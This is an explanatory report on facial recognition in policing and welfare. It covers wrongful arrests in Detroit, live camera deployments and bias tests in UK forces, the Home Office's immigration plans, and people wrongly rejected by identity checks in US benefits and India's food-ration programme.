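In each case, the police could say that they had not made the arrest on the match alone, because a witness had confirmed it. But a witness's choice is useful evidence only if the witness could easily have rejected the suspect, and a face search makes that less likely. The software searches a huge gallery for the people who most resemble the offender. If it returns an innocent lookalike, the resemblance that gave the photo a high score may also fool the witness.

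Suppose a photo line-up of six people doesn't include the offender. A witness who guesses at random will pick the suspect one time in six. If the other five fit only a general description, but software selected the suspect because he looks like the offender, the witness will probably pick him far more often. The detective then has a software match and a witness identification that both come from the same resemblance.

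Most participants in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment picked an innocent person even though they could look at the robber's picture, whereas most witnesses have only their memory.

Evidence that does not depend on appearance would be a better test of a match. A phone record, a fingerprint at the scene or a stolen item in the suspect's home could support the match, and a solid alibi could rule it out. These checks take more work than a line-up, but the police had time for them in all four cases, because no officer was facing a suspect and having to decide at once.

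### What Detroit changed, and what its figures show

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to stricter rules. Police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a face search followed directly by a line-up. Before they put a person's photo in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant.

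The rule on line-ups matters most because it addresses the step that went wrong in all three Detroit cases. The older policy limited what detectives could do with a match, but it still let them use one to get a witness identification within days.

Detroit police ran 136 searches in 2021, the most in any year. The number fell to 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. The 2025 searches concerned three murders, three aggravated assaults and two robberies, among other matters, and every request was for a black male. Only one produced an investigative lead, according to the city's Board of Police Commissioners.

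Stricter rules may have discouraged searches, and Biometric Update attributes the fall partly to the settlement. But the number of searches had already dropped by about a quarter between 2021 and 2023. Woodruff's lawsuit and the publicity around it also came in 2023, so we can't tell from the annual totals how much of the fall was due to the settlement and how much to the embarrassment and legal costs that came before it.

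The drop in searches also does not prove that the remaining ones are safer. At least one of the 100 searches in 2023 led to a wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. At that rate, nine searches a year would lead to a wrongful arrest about once in 11 years, so the city could learn almost nothing about whether its new rules work from a single year without one. The real rate in 2023 may have been higher, since some mistaken arrests never come to light.

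The totals also cannot show whether detectives left crimes unsolved because they searched less. A city would need to compare similar cases with and without a search to find out. Victoria Camille, a member of the police board, welcomes the drop in searches and wants the technology kept as a last resort. Detroit has spent nothing on its own system since 2022, partly because it can use Michigan State Police's. The department can therefore search rarely without justifying the cost of a contract.

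Police who defend the technology blame the wrongful arrests on the detectives. James White, Detroit's police chief when Woodruff sued, said that poor investigative work, not the software, had led to her arrest. In this view, a properly used search gives investigators a name to look into when they have only a face on video. If other evidence then clears the person, the police have spent some time on the lead, but the person need never be arrested.

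White was right that a detective could have prevented each arrest. But he understates the software's part, because the searches supplied the lookalikes whom the witnesses then picked. His argument also depends on how often the leads are useful. Eight of Detroit's nine searches in 2025 produced no leads, perhaps because the images were poor, the offenders were not in the gallery or examiners had become more careful about rejecting weak matches. To test the police's claim, a department would have to record whether each lead proved correct and what evidence, apart from the suspect's face, supported the arrest.

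## What happens when cameras screen crowds for wanted people?

British police scan millions of faces a year with live facial recognition, and by their own count the cameras flag very few innocent people. Much less is known about how many wanted people the cameras miss. The same software recognised 51 per cent of the people it was meant to find in one test and 89 per cent in another, and it recognised black men best in both. The Home Office now plans to use the cameras to look for people who have broken immigration rules without committing a crime.

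### One deployment, step by step

Essex Police, whose county lies north-east of London, describes its procedure on its website. In *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026), the officer who authorises the deployments, sets out who may go on a watchlist.

1. An officer applies to a senior officer for permission, giving the purpose of the deployment and the evidence for including each person on the watchlist. The list may include people wanted by the courts, suspects, people whose bail conditions or court orders ban them from the area, missing people at increased risk, and people who may harm themselves or others. For less serious offences, it usually covers only the town where the cameras will be.
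2. Police load the photos, most of which come from their own records. Recent Essex watchlists held between about 1,900 and 2,600 entries.
3. They set the threshold, which in Essex is 55 on a scale from 1 to 100. The force normally announces the date and place several days ahead.
4. Cameras film a defined area, and the software compares each face with the watchlist. If there is no match, it deletes the face data in under a second.
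5. A match triggers an alert, and an operator compares the two images. If they seem to show the same person, officers on the street approach the person and confirm their identity before doing anything else.
6. Police delete the watchlist within 24 hours. They keep details of the people they stopped, and ordinary video of the area for up to 31 days. Passers-by therefore remain on film for a time, although the system no longer holds templates of their faces.

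People on the watchlist cannot opt out, but anyone may avoid the cameras. Essex Police says that avoiding them is not in itself a reason for officers to approach someone.

London's Metropolitan Police uses a watchlist of about 17,000 people. The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes two alerts at a deployment in Victoria. After the first, officers briefly questioned a man and let him go. Police later said he was on the list because of court restrictions, not an arrest warrant. About half an hour later, after the second alert, officers handcuffed a man and took him into custody.

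### What the police figures count

In the table of recent results, the Met's annual figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and The Straits Times. The figures for fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) and Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The railway figures come from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The first Essex row comes from Jennings, and the second is the total for the 16 deployments on the force's website in June 2026.

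| Deployments | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Met fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| London railway trial | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Essex, before its pause in August 2025 | 2,586,230 | 4 | 120 |
| Essex, 16 deployments | 281,344 | 0 | 44 |

The Met reports its ten false alerts as 0.0003 per cent of faces scanned, or about one in 300,000. That rate is tiny partly because it counts every face scanned, and nearly all of them belong to people who are not on the watchlist. The share of alerts that were wrong is much larger. It was just over 1 per cent in Essex before the pause, and at most about 1 per cent in London if each of the 962 arrests there followed a correct alert.

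The false alert rate per face measures a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged, but an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. That share depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If 100,000 people passed a camera and the software performed as it did in the National Physical Laboratory's test, with a threshold of 55 and a watchlist of 18,000, it would produce about 18 false alerts. If 50 people on the watchlist walked past, it would also produce about 45 correct alerts, so about 28 per cent of all alerts would be wrong. If only five walked past, 80 per cent would be wrong, even though the false alert rate per face would be the same.

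Similarly, University of Essex researchers found that only eight of 42 matches were correct across six early Met trials, as Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. Today's figures are far better on either measure.

National guidance suggests that forces should normally have fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. Under that standard, the Met could have sent officers nearly 3,000 false alerts in its reporting year, or three for every arrest.

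Essex Police has also published conflicting figures. Its website gives the same four false alerts as Jennings but only "more than 108,000" faces, which would mean one false alert in 27,000 faces instead of one in 647,000. Jennings's total is more believable, because the website's works out at about 1,400 faces per deployment, while the recent deployments averaged over 17,000. The website also equates a false alert rate of "less than 0.2%" with one in 57,000, but 0.2 per cent is one in 500. The two rates seem to come from the National Physical Laboratory's results for different watchlists, of 180,000 and 1,800 images.

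A false alert is counted only if someone notices the mistake. The 145 alerts in the 16 Essex deployments were all recorded as correct, and 118 of them led to a correct stop. For most of the other 27, the operator's comparison of two images was probably the only check. Greater Manchester Police separates alerts that officers have confirmed from those they have not. Its *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 15 alerts from cameras in Manchester on 12 December 2025, with 13 confirmed as correct and two listed as true but unconfirmed.

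The record for one of the 16 Essex deployments also includes an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alert. Officers may have received a correct alert and then stopped the wrong person in the crowd, a mistake that testing the software would not reveal.

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved black people. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If the share was a quarter and each false alert was independent, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about four times in 10,000. If it was half, chance would do so about one time in 18. The Met's conclusion is hard to accept unless black people made up around half the crowd.

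### How an alert changes what officers do

An officer on patrol usually becomes suspicious of a person after noticing something about them. With live facial recognition, the officer already has a reason for suspicion before looking at the person, because the software has linked them to someone who is wanted. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* (2026) reports that a growing body of research suggests this changes whom police regard as suspicious and weakens human review.

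The laboratory work on automation bias described earlier makes this plausible, because people who saw the label "same person" needed less likeness to accept a match. The Met's ten false alerts provide a small test in real conditions. Officers did not stop four of the people and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Human review therefore prevented at most four of ten possible wrongful stops.

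That is a worse result than the volunteers achieved in the experiments, but ten cases are very few and an officer's task is different. The volunteers had unlimited time to compare two photos, while an officer may have seconds before the person disappears into a station, and may stop someone to resolve a doubt rather than because the match looks convincing. The Met says that no false alert has led to an arrest, so officers seem to have corrected the errors they missed in the images once they spoke to the person, though an innocent person still has to prove who they are.

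Correct alerts can also lead officers to stop a wider range of people, including some whom a patrol officer would not have recognised and so would have had no reason to speak to. In the 16 Essex deployments, 44 of the 145 alerts ended in an arrest and 49 in some other recorded outcome. Many of the other 52 may have involved people who were complying with a court order when the camera recognised them. Big Brother Watch (2025), a group that campaigns against the technology, objects that most people flagged in London were not the serious wanted criminals police say they are looking for.

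### Two tests of the Essex cameras

Essex Police began regular deployments in August 2024 with software from Corsight, an Israeli company. According to Computer Weekly, critics pointed out that the force's equality assessment relied on tests of different software used by other forces. The force then obtained two tests of its own system, from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory. It received the Cambridge results first and paused deployments because of them. The last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025, but the public learned of the pause only in March 2026, through an audit by the data protection regulator.

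The Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans during deployments in Chelmsford. At the threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It was more likely to recognise men than women, and more likely to recognise black people than people from other ethnic groups. The difference by ethnicity was statistically significant.

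In the National Physical Laboratory's test, described earlier, the software recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers at the same threshold. The rate was highest for black men, at 94 per cent, and lowest for white men, at 86 per cent, but the laboratory did not find the differences between groups statistically significant.

The laboratory's conditions may explain part of the gap between 51 and 89 per cent. Its volunteers walked past on bright, sunny days and were told not to look down at their phones, and the watchlist photos were taken the same day. Police photos can be years old, and wanted people have reason to hide their faces. The Cambridge figure of 51 per cent is probably the better guide to how well a camera van works in an Essex high street. If so, about half the wanted people who pass go unnoticed.

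Both studies ranked black men first, so they disagree about ethnicity less than they appear to. When the laboratory compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity at once, it found differences that chance alone would produce about 15 per cent of the time. The gap between black and white men is stronger evidence of a real difference, at about three times its standard error (a measure of how much the result would vary by chance). But these were the highest and lowest of the six groups, and picking them out after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

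The laboratory's test also did not separate the effect of ethnicity from that of the test day. More of its black volunteers came on 28 July 2022 than on any other day, and the software recognised 93 per cent of all volunteers that day, compared with 84 per cent on 7 July. Some of the apparent effect of ethnicity may therefore come from differences in location and lighting. The study neither confirms nor rules out the bias that Cambridge found.

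Both studies found that false alerts were rare. In the Cambridge study, four of the six people misidentified were black, although black people made up a quarter of the sample. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the researchers called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". However, Essex Police says in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that neither study showed the algorithm disproportionately misidentifying people.

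Cambridge suggested a threshold below 55 to narrow the gap in correct recognition. The laboratory's results, from a watchlist of 180,000 images, show the drawback of a lower threshold.

| Threshold | Black men recognised | White men recognised | False alerts, black women | False alerts, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 97% | 92% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 50 | 96% | 89% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 55 | 94% | 86% | 0.8% | 0% |
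| 60 | 92% | 83% | 0.3% | 0% |

Lowering the threshold makes detection rates for wanted people more equal across groups, but makes false alert rates for innocent people less equal. The differences in false alerts were statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below. At 55, only three volunteers triggered any false alerts, too few to compare groups.

All the false alert rates would be far lower with a watchlist as short as those in Essex. The laboratory judged the software fair at a threshold of 50 with 1,800 images, but not with 18,000. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, told Essex that lowering the threshold to 51 would identify 1.7 per cent more people but increase false alarms by 0.23 per cent, and that this trade-off was not necessarily worth it. The 0.23 per cent figure appears to be based on the 180,000-image list. With 2,300 images, the lower threshold would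 produce about three extra false alerts per 100,000 faces. Judging by how many alerts Essex gets, it would probably also find one or two more people on the watchlist, so Taylor's conclusion still holds.

Essex's data ethics committee advised the force not to ignore either study and to bring the two research teams together to explain the difference, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The force revised its procedures, asked Corsight to reduce the disparity, and had the system reject poor-quality images, which the force blamed for the four false alerts. It resumed deployments in April 2026, still at a threshold of 55.

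Corsight later announced that the resumed deployments had scanned 353,000 faces and led to 57 arrests without a false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This is good evidence that false alerts are still rare, but it cannot show whether the disparity in recognition has gone. Essex Police says its data show no disparity after an alert, a stop or an arrest, but those data do not include people the cameras missed, and the force does not routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists. It would need another test with volunteers to find out whether the disparity remains.

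### Would patrols have found the same people?

Police defend the cameras by arguing that no officer could do this job by eye. Essex Police compares the task to standing on a busy high street with photos of 1,000 people and picking them out as they pass. The experiments with passport officers described earlier support this argument, since people make many mistakes even when matching one unfamiliar face to one photo.

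Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on live facial recognition, told The Straits Times that the cameras had spotted a convicted paedophile holding hands with an eight-year-old girl. He is now back in prison. A passing patrol would have had little reason to stop him. The Met credits the technology with about 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024, and Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood plans to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50. She has said she wants to use technology in criminal justice so that the eyes of the state "can be on you at all times".

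The arrests show that the cameras find wanted people, but not how many of those people police would have caught anyway, by visiting an address or at a later arrest, or how many officers the work took. In Croydon, the Met made one arrest for every 35 minutes of operation, and it says the fixed cameras halved the average time to locate a wanted person compared with vans. A fair comparison with patrols would count the hours of every officer who watched the screens or waited in the street.

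The Met also reports in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent during the Croydon pilot, compared with the same period a year earlier. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras would have run for only about 100 hours in six months to produce the 173 arrests. Arresting 173 wanted people might still have prevented crimes, but without a comparison with similar areas, the fall could have had other causes.

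Results also vary greatly by place. The London railway trial cost £320,000 and scanned more faces than the Croydon cameras, but did not lead directly to any arrests. The watchlist and the choice of location may matter as much as the software, and adding more vans may not increase arrests in proportion.

### What the Information Commissioner's audits found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has carried out five audits of police use of facial recognition, in South Wales and Gwent, Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. It planned to audit the Metropolitan Police later in 2026. Its summary, *Facial recognition in policing*, reports mixed findings.

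The forces had generally identified and documented a lawful basis for their work. They took care not to use more data than they needed in live deployments, and they had procedures for reporting data breaches. Live facial recognition generally met the rules better than searches of stored images, which attract less public attention because they don't involve a visible van in the street.

The ICO found four areas that needed urgent work:

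- senior oversight, accountability and staff training
- records of what personal information forces use, where it comes from and who receives it
- the sources of images for searches of stored photos, and how long forces keep them
- checks on accuracy, and steps to reduce unfairness or bias

It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The gaps in training and accuracy checks matter most for human review, because officers who do not know how the system fails cannot easily tell a bad alert from a good one. A force cannot tell its officers what to look for if it does not measure errors.

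The ICO gave Essex Police a "reasonable" level of assurance on live facial recognition while the force had its cameras switched off over possible bias. The rating concerned compliance with data protection law, including whether the force was managing that risk, so a favourable audit is not evidence that the cameras treat people equally. The two separate tests measured the bias.

### From wanted criminals to immigration enforcement

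Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Home Office's Immigration Enforcement department ran three trials of facial recognition at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries from Ireland. It was looking for people with deportation orders against them or warrants for immigration-related crimes. As in police deployments, an officer made the final decision on a match, according to Immigration Enforcement's *Equality Impact Assessment*.

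The cameras recorded 10,264 faces and produced two alerts, both correct. Officers made four stops, three of which ended in an arrest or another formal outcome, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). The watchlists held between 1,942 and 6,535 entries.

The table lists two of the stops, both on 25 February, with zero alerts. The Home Office has not explained why. Officers may have found those people by ordinary checks, or someone may have failed to record the alerts. If the table is right, the cameras led to only two of the four stops and one of the three outcomes.

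The trials recorded no false alerts, but they were too small to show that the system would be accurate in a larger crowd. If the system averaged one false alert per 3,400 or so faces, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none among 10,264. At that rate, a station with 100,000 passengers a day would have about 29 false alerts daily. The much larger police deployments suggest that the real rate is lower, provided the watchlist and threshold are similar.

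The Home Office published new guidance on 8 October 2026. It covers watchlist safeguards, cooperation with police and accuracy thresholds (McConvey, 2026, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*). The guidance and a data protection assessment published later that month describe much wider use than in the trials. Officials could place cameras at transport hubs and large public events. Watchlists could include people who have overstayed a visa or entered without permission, some of whom have broken civil rules but committed no crime, Eastern Eye reports. They would exclude anyone under 18.

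The Home Office argues that cameras would cause less disruption than repeated visits to homes and workplaces. That may be true for the neighbours and colleagues of someone it is looking for, but a camera at a station scans every passenger, many more people than a visit to one address affects. Adding civil breaches could also make the watchlist much longer, and false alerts rise roughly in proportion to its length.

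The plans also weaken the usual justification for scanning a crowd, that the people on the list may be dangerous. Many respondents to a government consultation, which drew 13,845 responses, argued that police should use the technology only when it is clearly needed and less intrusive methods would not work, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. The government says it accepts that use must be necessary and proportionate, and in November 2026 it announced legislation on police use. It has not confirmed a national rollout for immigration enforcement and says it is considering further trials.

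## What happens to people whom the system does not recognise?

A person whom a face check fails to recognise has to prove their identity another way. This is easy at an airport, where an officer nearby can check their passport. It is much harder for someone applying for a benefit from home, or collecting food from a worker whose phone app requires a match. In 2021, Americans who failed an online face check for unemployment benefits waited hours for a video call. In India, some pregnant women have gone months without the food rations they were entitled to.

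### How remote identity proofing works

Officials used to examine an applicant's identity documents in person. Remote identity proofing uses tools such as face matching to do this without a visit, as *Equity in action* (2024), a US government web page, explains. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, describe the usual process:

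1. The applicant photographs an identity document, such as a driving licence, with a phone. Software checks that the picture is usable and that the document looks genuine.
2. The applicant takes a selfie.
3. A liveness check tests whether the camera is pointing at a living person and not at a photo or a mask. Some systems ask the person to blink.
4. The software compares the selfie with the photo on the document. This is verification, the same one-to-one comparison that TSA's scanners make.
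5. If any step fails, the applicant may be able to try again. Otherwise they need a fallback check, such as a video call with a member of staff or a visit to an office.

Only a failure at the fourth step is a false non-match, but a cracked phone camera or an expired licence can also stop a genuine applicant. More accurate matching software would not fix either problem. Fatima and colleagues therefore count wrongful rejections at every step.

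### ID.me and the queue for a human

ID.me is a private company that checks identities for governments. By April 2022, 10 federal agencies and 30 state governments were using it, according to a letter to the company from the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022). At least 25 state agencies had hired it, for nearly $45 million in all, to keep identity thieves away from unemployment benefits and other programmes.

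ID.me told Congress that its automated face check could not verify 10 to 15 per cent of users. The company sent them to a video chat with staff it called "trusted referees". More than 22 million Americans lost their jobs during the pandemic and ID.me served about half the country, so hundreds of thousands of people may have needed a call. These figures come from *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022), by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

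In April 2021, the average wait for a call was more than four hours in 14 of the 21 states where ID.me checked unemployment claims. It was nearly six hours in Washington state and nearly ten in North Dakota. At four hours each, every 1,000 applicants spent 4,000 hours waiting, or almost two years of full-time work, and agencies do not count this time in their budgets.

The wait was worst for people who had no computer or phone of their own. In 2021, about 15 per cent of American adults had no smartphone and 23 per cent had no desktop or laptop. Someone using a shared computer in a public library cannot easily stay in a queue for half a day. An appointment would have solved this, but ID.me had removed appointments because it decided they were "hindering efficiency".

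New Jersey's average wait that month was six minutes. The state had hired another company to check claimants in person, and the House investigators attribute the shorter wait to this. One state is weak evidence, since New Jersey may have had fewer claimants or a different mix of them, but in-person checks would have taken people out of the video queue.

ID.me said it regretted the long waits. The Independent's *IRS contractor gets more scrutiny in congressional report* also notes that the company had won credit for helping to prevent billions of dollars in fraud. Identity theft was a real problem in pandemic benefits, though nobody knows its exact extent. The company's chief executive claimed in June 2021 that fraud had cost more than $400 billion, but ID.me could not give Congress a method for that figure. The Labor Department's inspector general identified $45.7 billion in potential fraud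 and put all potentially improper payments, which include honest mistakes, at $163 billion.

### The search that ID.me had not mentioned

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, hired ID.me in 2021 for a child tax credit. At a meeting that April, the company told IRS officials that waits for video calls were "about 2 hours as of today". House investigators concluded that the company had played down the problem, although a single day's figure can differ from a monthly average.

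The IRS later planned to use ID.me for taxpayers' online accounts, and a dispute began over what the company did with their selfies. ID.me had said it used only one-to-one verification, but in January 2022 its chief executive, Blake Hall, acknowledged that it also ran a one-to-many search, comparing new selfies with a gallery to catch thieves enrolling under several names.

An honest applicant could therefore also fail if the system matched their face to someone else's in the gallery. A person who had agreed to one-to-one verification had no reason to expect that.

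In February 2022, after public criticism over privacy and security, the IRS announced that it would stop using ID.me's face checks. It then kept ID.me as a supplier but let taxpayers choose a live video interview with no face scan. This protected people who objected to the technology, but it also gave people another reason to join the queue for a human interviewer.

### Why Login.gov held back

In 2022, the General Services Administration (GSA) decided not to use face matching in Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, until a rigorous review showed that it would not harm vulnerable groups. The agency was worried that leading commercial products wrongly rejected Black people more often than others, according to Biometric Update's *GSA finds bias in facial recognition errors, plans tests but no deployment*.

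GSA did not make clear to the agencies relying on Login.gov that this caution left them with less protection against impostors than they thought. IAL2, the federal standard for stronger remote identity proofing, required a comparison between the applicant and the identity document, which Login.gov did not make. In March 2023, GSA's inspector general found that officials had nevertheless told agencies that the service met the standard, and had billed them more than $10 million for services that included the supposedly compliant checks.

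GSA then changed course. It tested face matching and in 2024 began offering it to agencies through Login.gov. Applicants can visit a post office instead, so those whom the system rejects have an option that does not depend on their phone.

### What GSA's study found

GSA and university researchers ran the Fatima et al. study to prepare for the change. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people across the United States tried five commercial products on their own phones, in random order. The researchers reviewed the transactions by hand to exclude fraudulent ones, so nearly every rejection was a mistake. They gave the products animal names to hide the vendors.

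| Product | Genuine applicants rejected | Margin, in percentage points | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | Black people and people with darker skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | None |

Fatima and colleagues call a product "equitable" if every group's rejection rate falls within a margin around the product's average. The margin allows for chance differences and is wider for groups with few members. For Badger, a group could have a rejection rate of 22 per cent, against an average of 14 per cent, and still fall within the margin. The label therefore means that the researchers found no clear difference between groups, which is weaker than showing that the rates were equal. A product can also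 meet the definition with a high overall rejection rate. Hedgehog did so despite rejecting more than half of all applicants, because no group fell outside its margin.

Even the best product GSA tested rejected genuine people more than ten times as often as TSA's matching algorithm does in NIST's tests. The NIST tests start with two existing photos, whereas GSA's volunteers had to photograph a card and themselves with whatever phone and lighting they had. GSA's study does not separate rejections by step, so the matching software may have caused only a small part of them. GSA's open questions included which step rejected the most people and whether those with newer or more expensive phones did better. It promised a further report analysing each step, according to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024).

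The results could be higher or lower than they would be in real use. The volunteers did not learn whether they had passed, so they could not retake a blurred photo as a real applicant might. But the researchers left out people who gave up partway through, and they may have been the least comfortable with the technology.

The study also did not report how many impostors each product accepted. A product could reject fewer genuine applicants by being less strict, so an agency could not safely choose Marmot on these figures alone. Fatima and colleagues defend remote proofing despite the errors because in-person visits are less convenient, and checks based on a name, birth date and social security number are easier for thieves to pass.

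### India's case for checking faces

India has gone further than the United States by making face checks a condition of receiving food. Its child nutrition programme gives take-home rations to pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children through about 1.4 million village centres called anganwadis. Since July 2025, the women who run the centres have had to confirm recipients' identities with a phone app, the Poshan Tracker, which compares a live picture with the photo in Aadhaar, the national identity database.

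The Ministry of Women and Child Development's *Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme* (2025) explains that the government wants the food to reach only the people registered for it. Without a check, a centre could claim rations for people who do not exist, or claim double rations for one person registered twice. A face match is meant to prove that a real, registered person collected the food.

Fraud is a reasonable concern. In August 2026, officials in one district of Rajasthan found more than 200,000 duplicated photos in the records of a rural jobs scheme, and suspected irregularities worth tens of millions of rupees, according to Webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026). But that scheme is separate from the food programme, and an agency can look for reused photos without refusing anyone whose face does not match. The ministry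 has not published how many false claims the face check has stopped in the food programme. Reetika Khera, an economist who studies welfare, says there is no rigorous evidence of how much food was being stolen.

Pensioners in Rajasthan must show once a year that they are alive, because relatives can go on collecting a pension after the pensioner dies. The state prefers fingerprint and face checks to one-time passwords sent to the pensioner's phone, which a relative can read out, even though those checks fail more often. Pulitzer Center's *No Match* (2026) reports that passwords worked in more than 90 per cent of attempts between January and April 2025, fingerprints in 76 per cent and face checks in 69 per cent.

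Those rates are per attempt, not per person. If each attempt had an independent 69 per cent chance of success, only 3 per cent of pensioners would still be unrecognised after three tries. The true share is probably higher, because causes such as an old photo or a disability make the same person fail repeatedly.

### How many people miss out?

The ministry reported at the end of 2025 that 27.9 million of about 47.3 million eligible people had received rations through the face system, according to *Over 52% eligible beneficiaries receive Take-Home Ration using facial recognition system* in The New Indian Express. The ministry gave this as 52.68 per cent, although the two numbers work out at 59 per cent. Rizwan (2026), in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, concludes that nearly half had been "locked out". The figures do not show this, because some people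 may have received food without a scan, and some centres in Jharkhand had received no food to hand out for two months.

By June 2026, the ministry reported that 97.87 per cent of recipients had completed the identity and face checks, leaving 932,322 who had not. The rate ranged from 75 per cent in Arunachal Pradesh to 99.94 per cent in Karnataka. Two members of parliament asked how many people had received food late or not at all because a check failed, but the ministry did not answer, according to The South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026).

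The rise to 98 per cent may also overstate the improvement, because a centre can raise its rate by deleting the people who fail. Anganwadi workers told Rizwan that supervisors pressed them to show "100%" on the dashboard and to replace three or four women per centre who kept failing with others who could pass. If four of a centre's 100 people fail, replacing them raises its rate from 96 to 100 per cent, but those four women lose their rations. The number of eligible people fell from about 47.3 million to 43.7 million in the six months to June. Children growing too old for the programme or a change in how the ministry counts could explain some of this fall. Only a record of why each name left the list would show how many people were removed because they failed the face check.

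### Five ways to fail

Rizwan interviewed more than 15 workers in three states and met women whose rations had stopped. Renu, a 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand, no longer looked like her Aadhaar photo, taken when she was 18. A perfect matching algorithm would have solved that problem, but she also could not receive the one-time password needed to start the process, because it went to a phone her husband had taken to a building site in Delhi.

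The app at first failed to recognise Ghisi Devi, a bedridden pensioner of about 90 in Rajasthan. Her room was dark, and she is hard of hearing and could not follow the instruction to blink. Her grandson carried her outside and set her down against a wall in the sunlight, where the app matched her face to her old photo.

Other people never reach the face scan because they lack the required documents. BOOM's *India’s Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* describes a four-year-old girl who cannot get an Aadhaar number because the government does not accept her hospital birth certificate. She could once have used her mother's number, but the app no longer recognises her mother's face.

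| What fails | Example | Would better matching software help? |
|---|---|---|
| The match | Renu's face has changed in eight years | Yes, up to a point |
| The picture or liveness check | Ghisi Devi's room is dark and she cannot follow the instruction to blink | Very little |
| The phone | The password goes to a husband in another city | No |
| The connection | A worker has to travel to find a signal | No |
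| The records | A child has no accepted birth certificate | No |

The government has tried to fix some of these problems. The app can match faces offline, and a woman who cannot come to the centre can name someone to collect for her. The ministry says the password and Aadhaar match are needed only once. Since February 2026, pregnant and nursing women have been able to register with another document, such as a voter card. The app still requires a face scan when a baby is registered under its father's or guardian's Aadhaar number.

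Pulitzer Center's *How I Investigated the Use of Facial Recognition in India’s Flagship Welfare* (2026), by Rizwan, explains that a Google tool in the app, ML Kit, only finds a face in the picture, and that a second, undisclosed system does the matching. Critics have sometimes wrongly blamed ML Kit for the decisions. Rizwan's earlier article did so, citing a researcher who found the tool inside the app, and Google replied that ML Kit cannot recognise individuals. Because the matching system is undisclosed, nobody outside the government can look up how accurate it is.

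Correcting a bad record is slow. Preeti, a pregnant woman in Bihar who had gone four months without rations, twice travelled four kilometres to update her photo. Both times, officials told her the server was down. In Delhi, Khera and a colleague surveyed 288 people at Aadhaar correction centres. Of those who had lost benefits through failed checks, 40 per cent had to visit more than once, according to The Wire's *Digital exclusion*.

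The same problems have appeared in the jobs scheme, where workers must pass a face check twice a day to prove attendance. In Telangana, the app has rejected people because of shadows, beards and faces swollen by fever, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026). About 5.7 million workers could not complete the scheme's identity check, and in August 2026 the government stopped making it compulsory for them, according to the Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam (2026).

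### Where the savings go

An agency that automates an identity check saves staff time on everyone who passes and spends some of it on everyone who fails. Suppose that a share *f* of genuine applicants fail, and that each failure takes *k* times as much staff time as an ordinary check at a desk. Leaving aside the cost of the software, the share of staff time saved is:

1 − *f* × *k*

The table applies this to three of the products in GSA's study.

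| Product | *f* | Saved if *k* = 1 | Saved if *k* = 2 | Saved if *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 84% | 68% | 37% |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 47% | −6% | −112% |

Handling a failure can easily take longer than an ordinary check. The applicant may ring a helpline, try again, ring back and then visit an office, where someone has to work out which step went wrong. With Marmot, the agency would still save time unless each failure took more than nine times as long as a desk check, but with Hedgehog it would lose time once a failure took twice as long. The calculation leaves out applicants' own time, so ID.me's clients could save money while claimants waited for hours.

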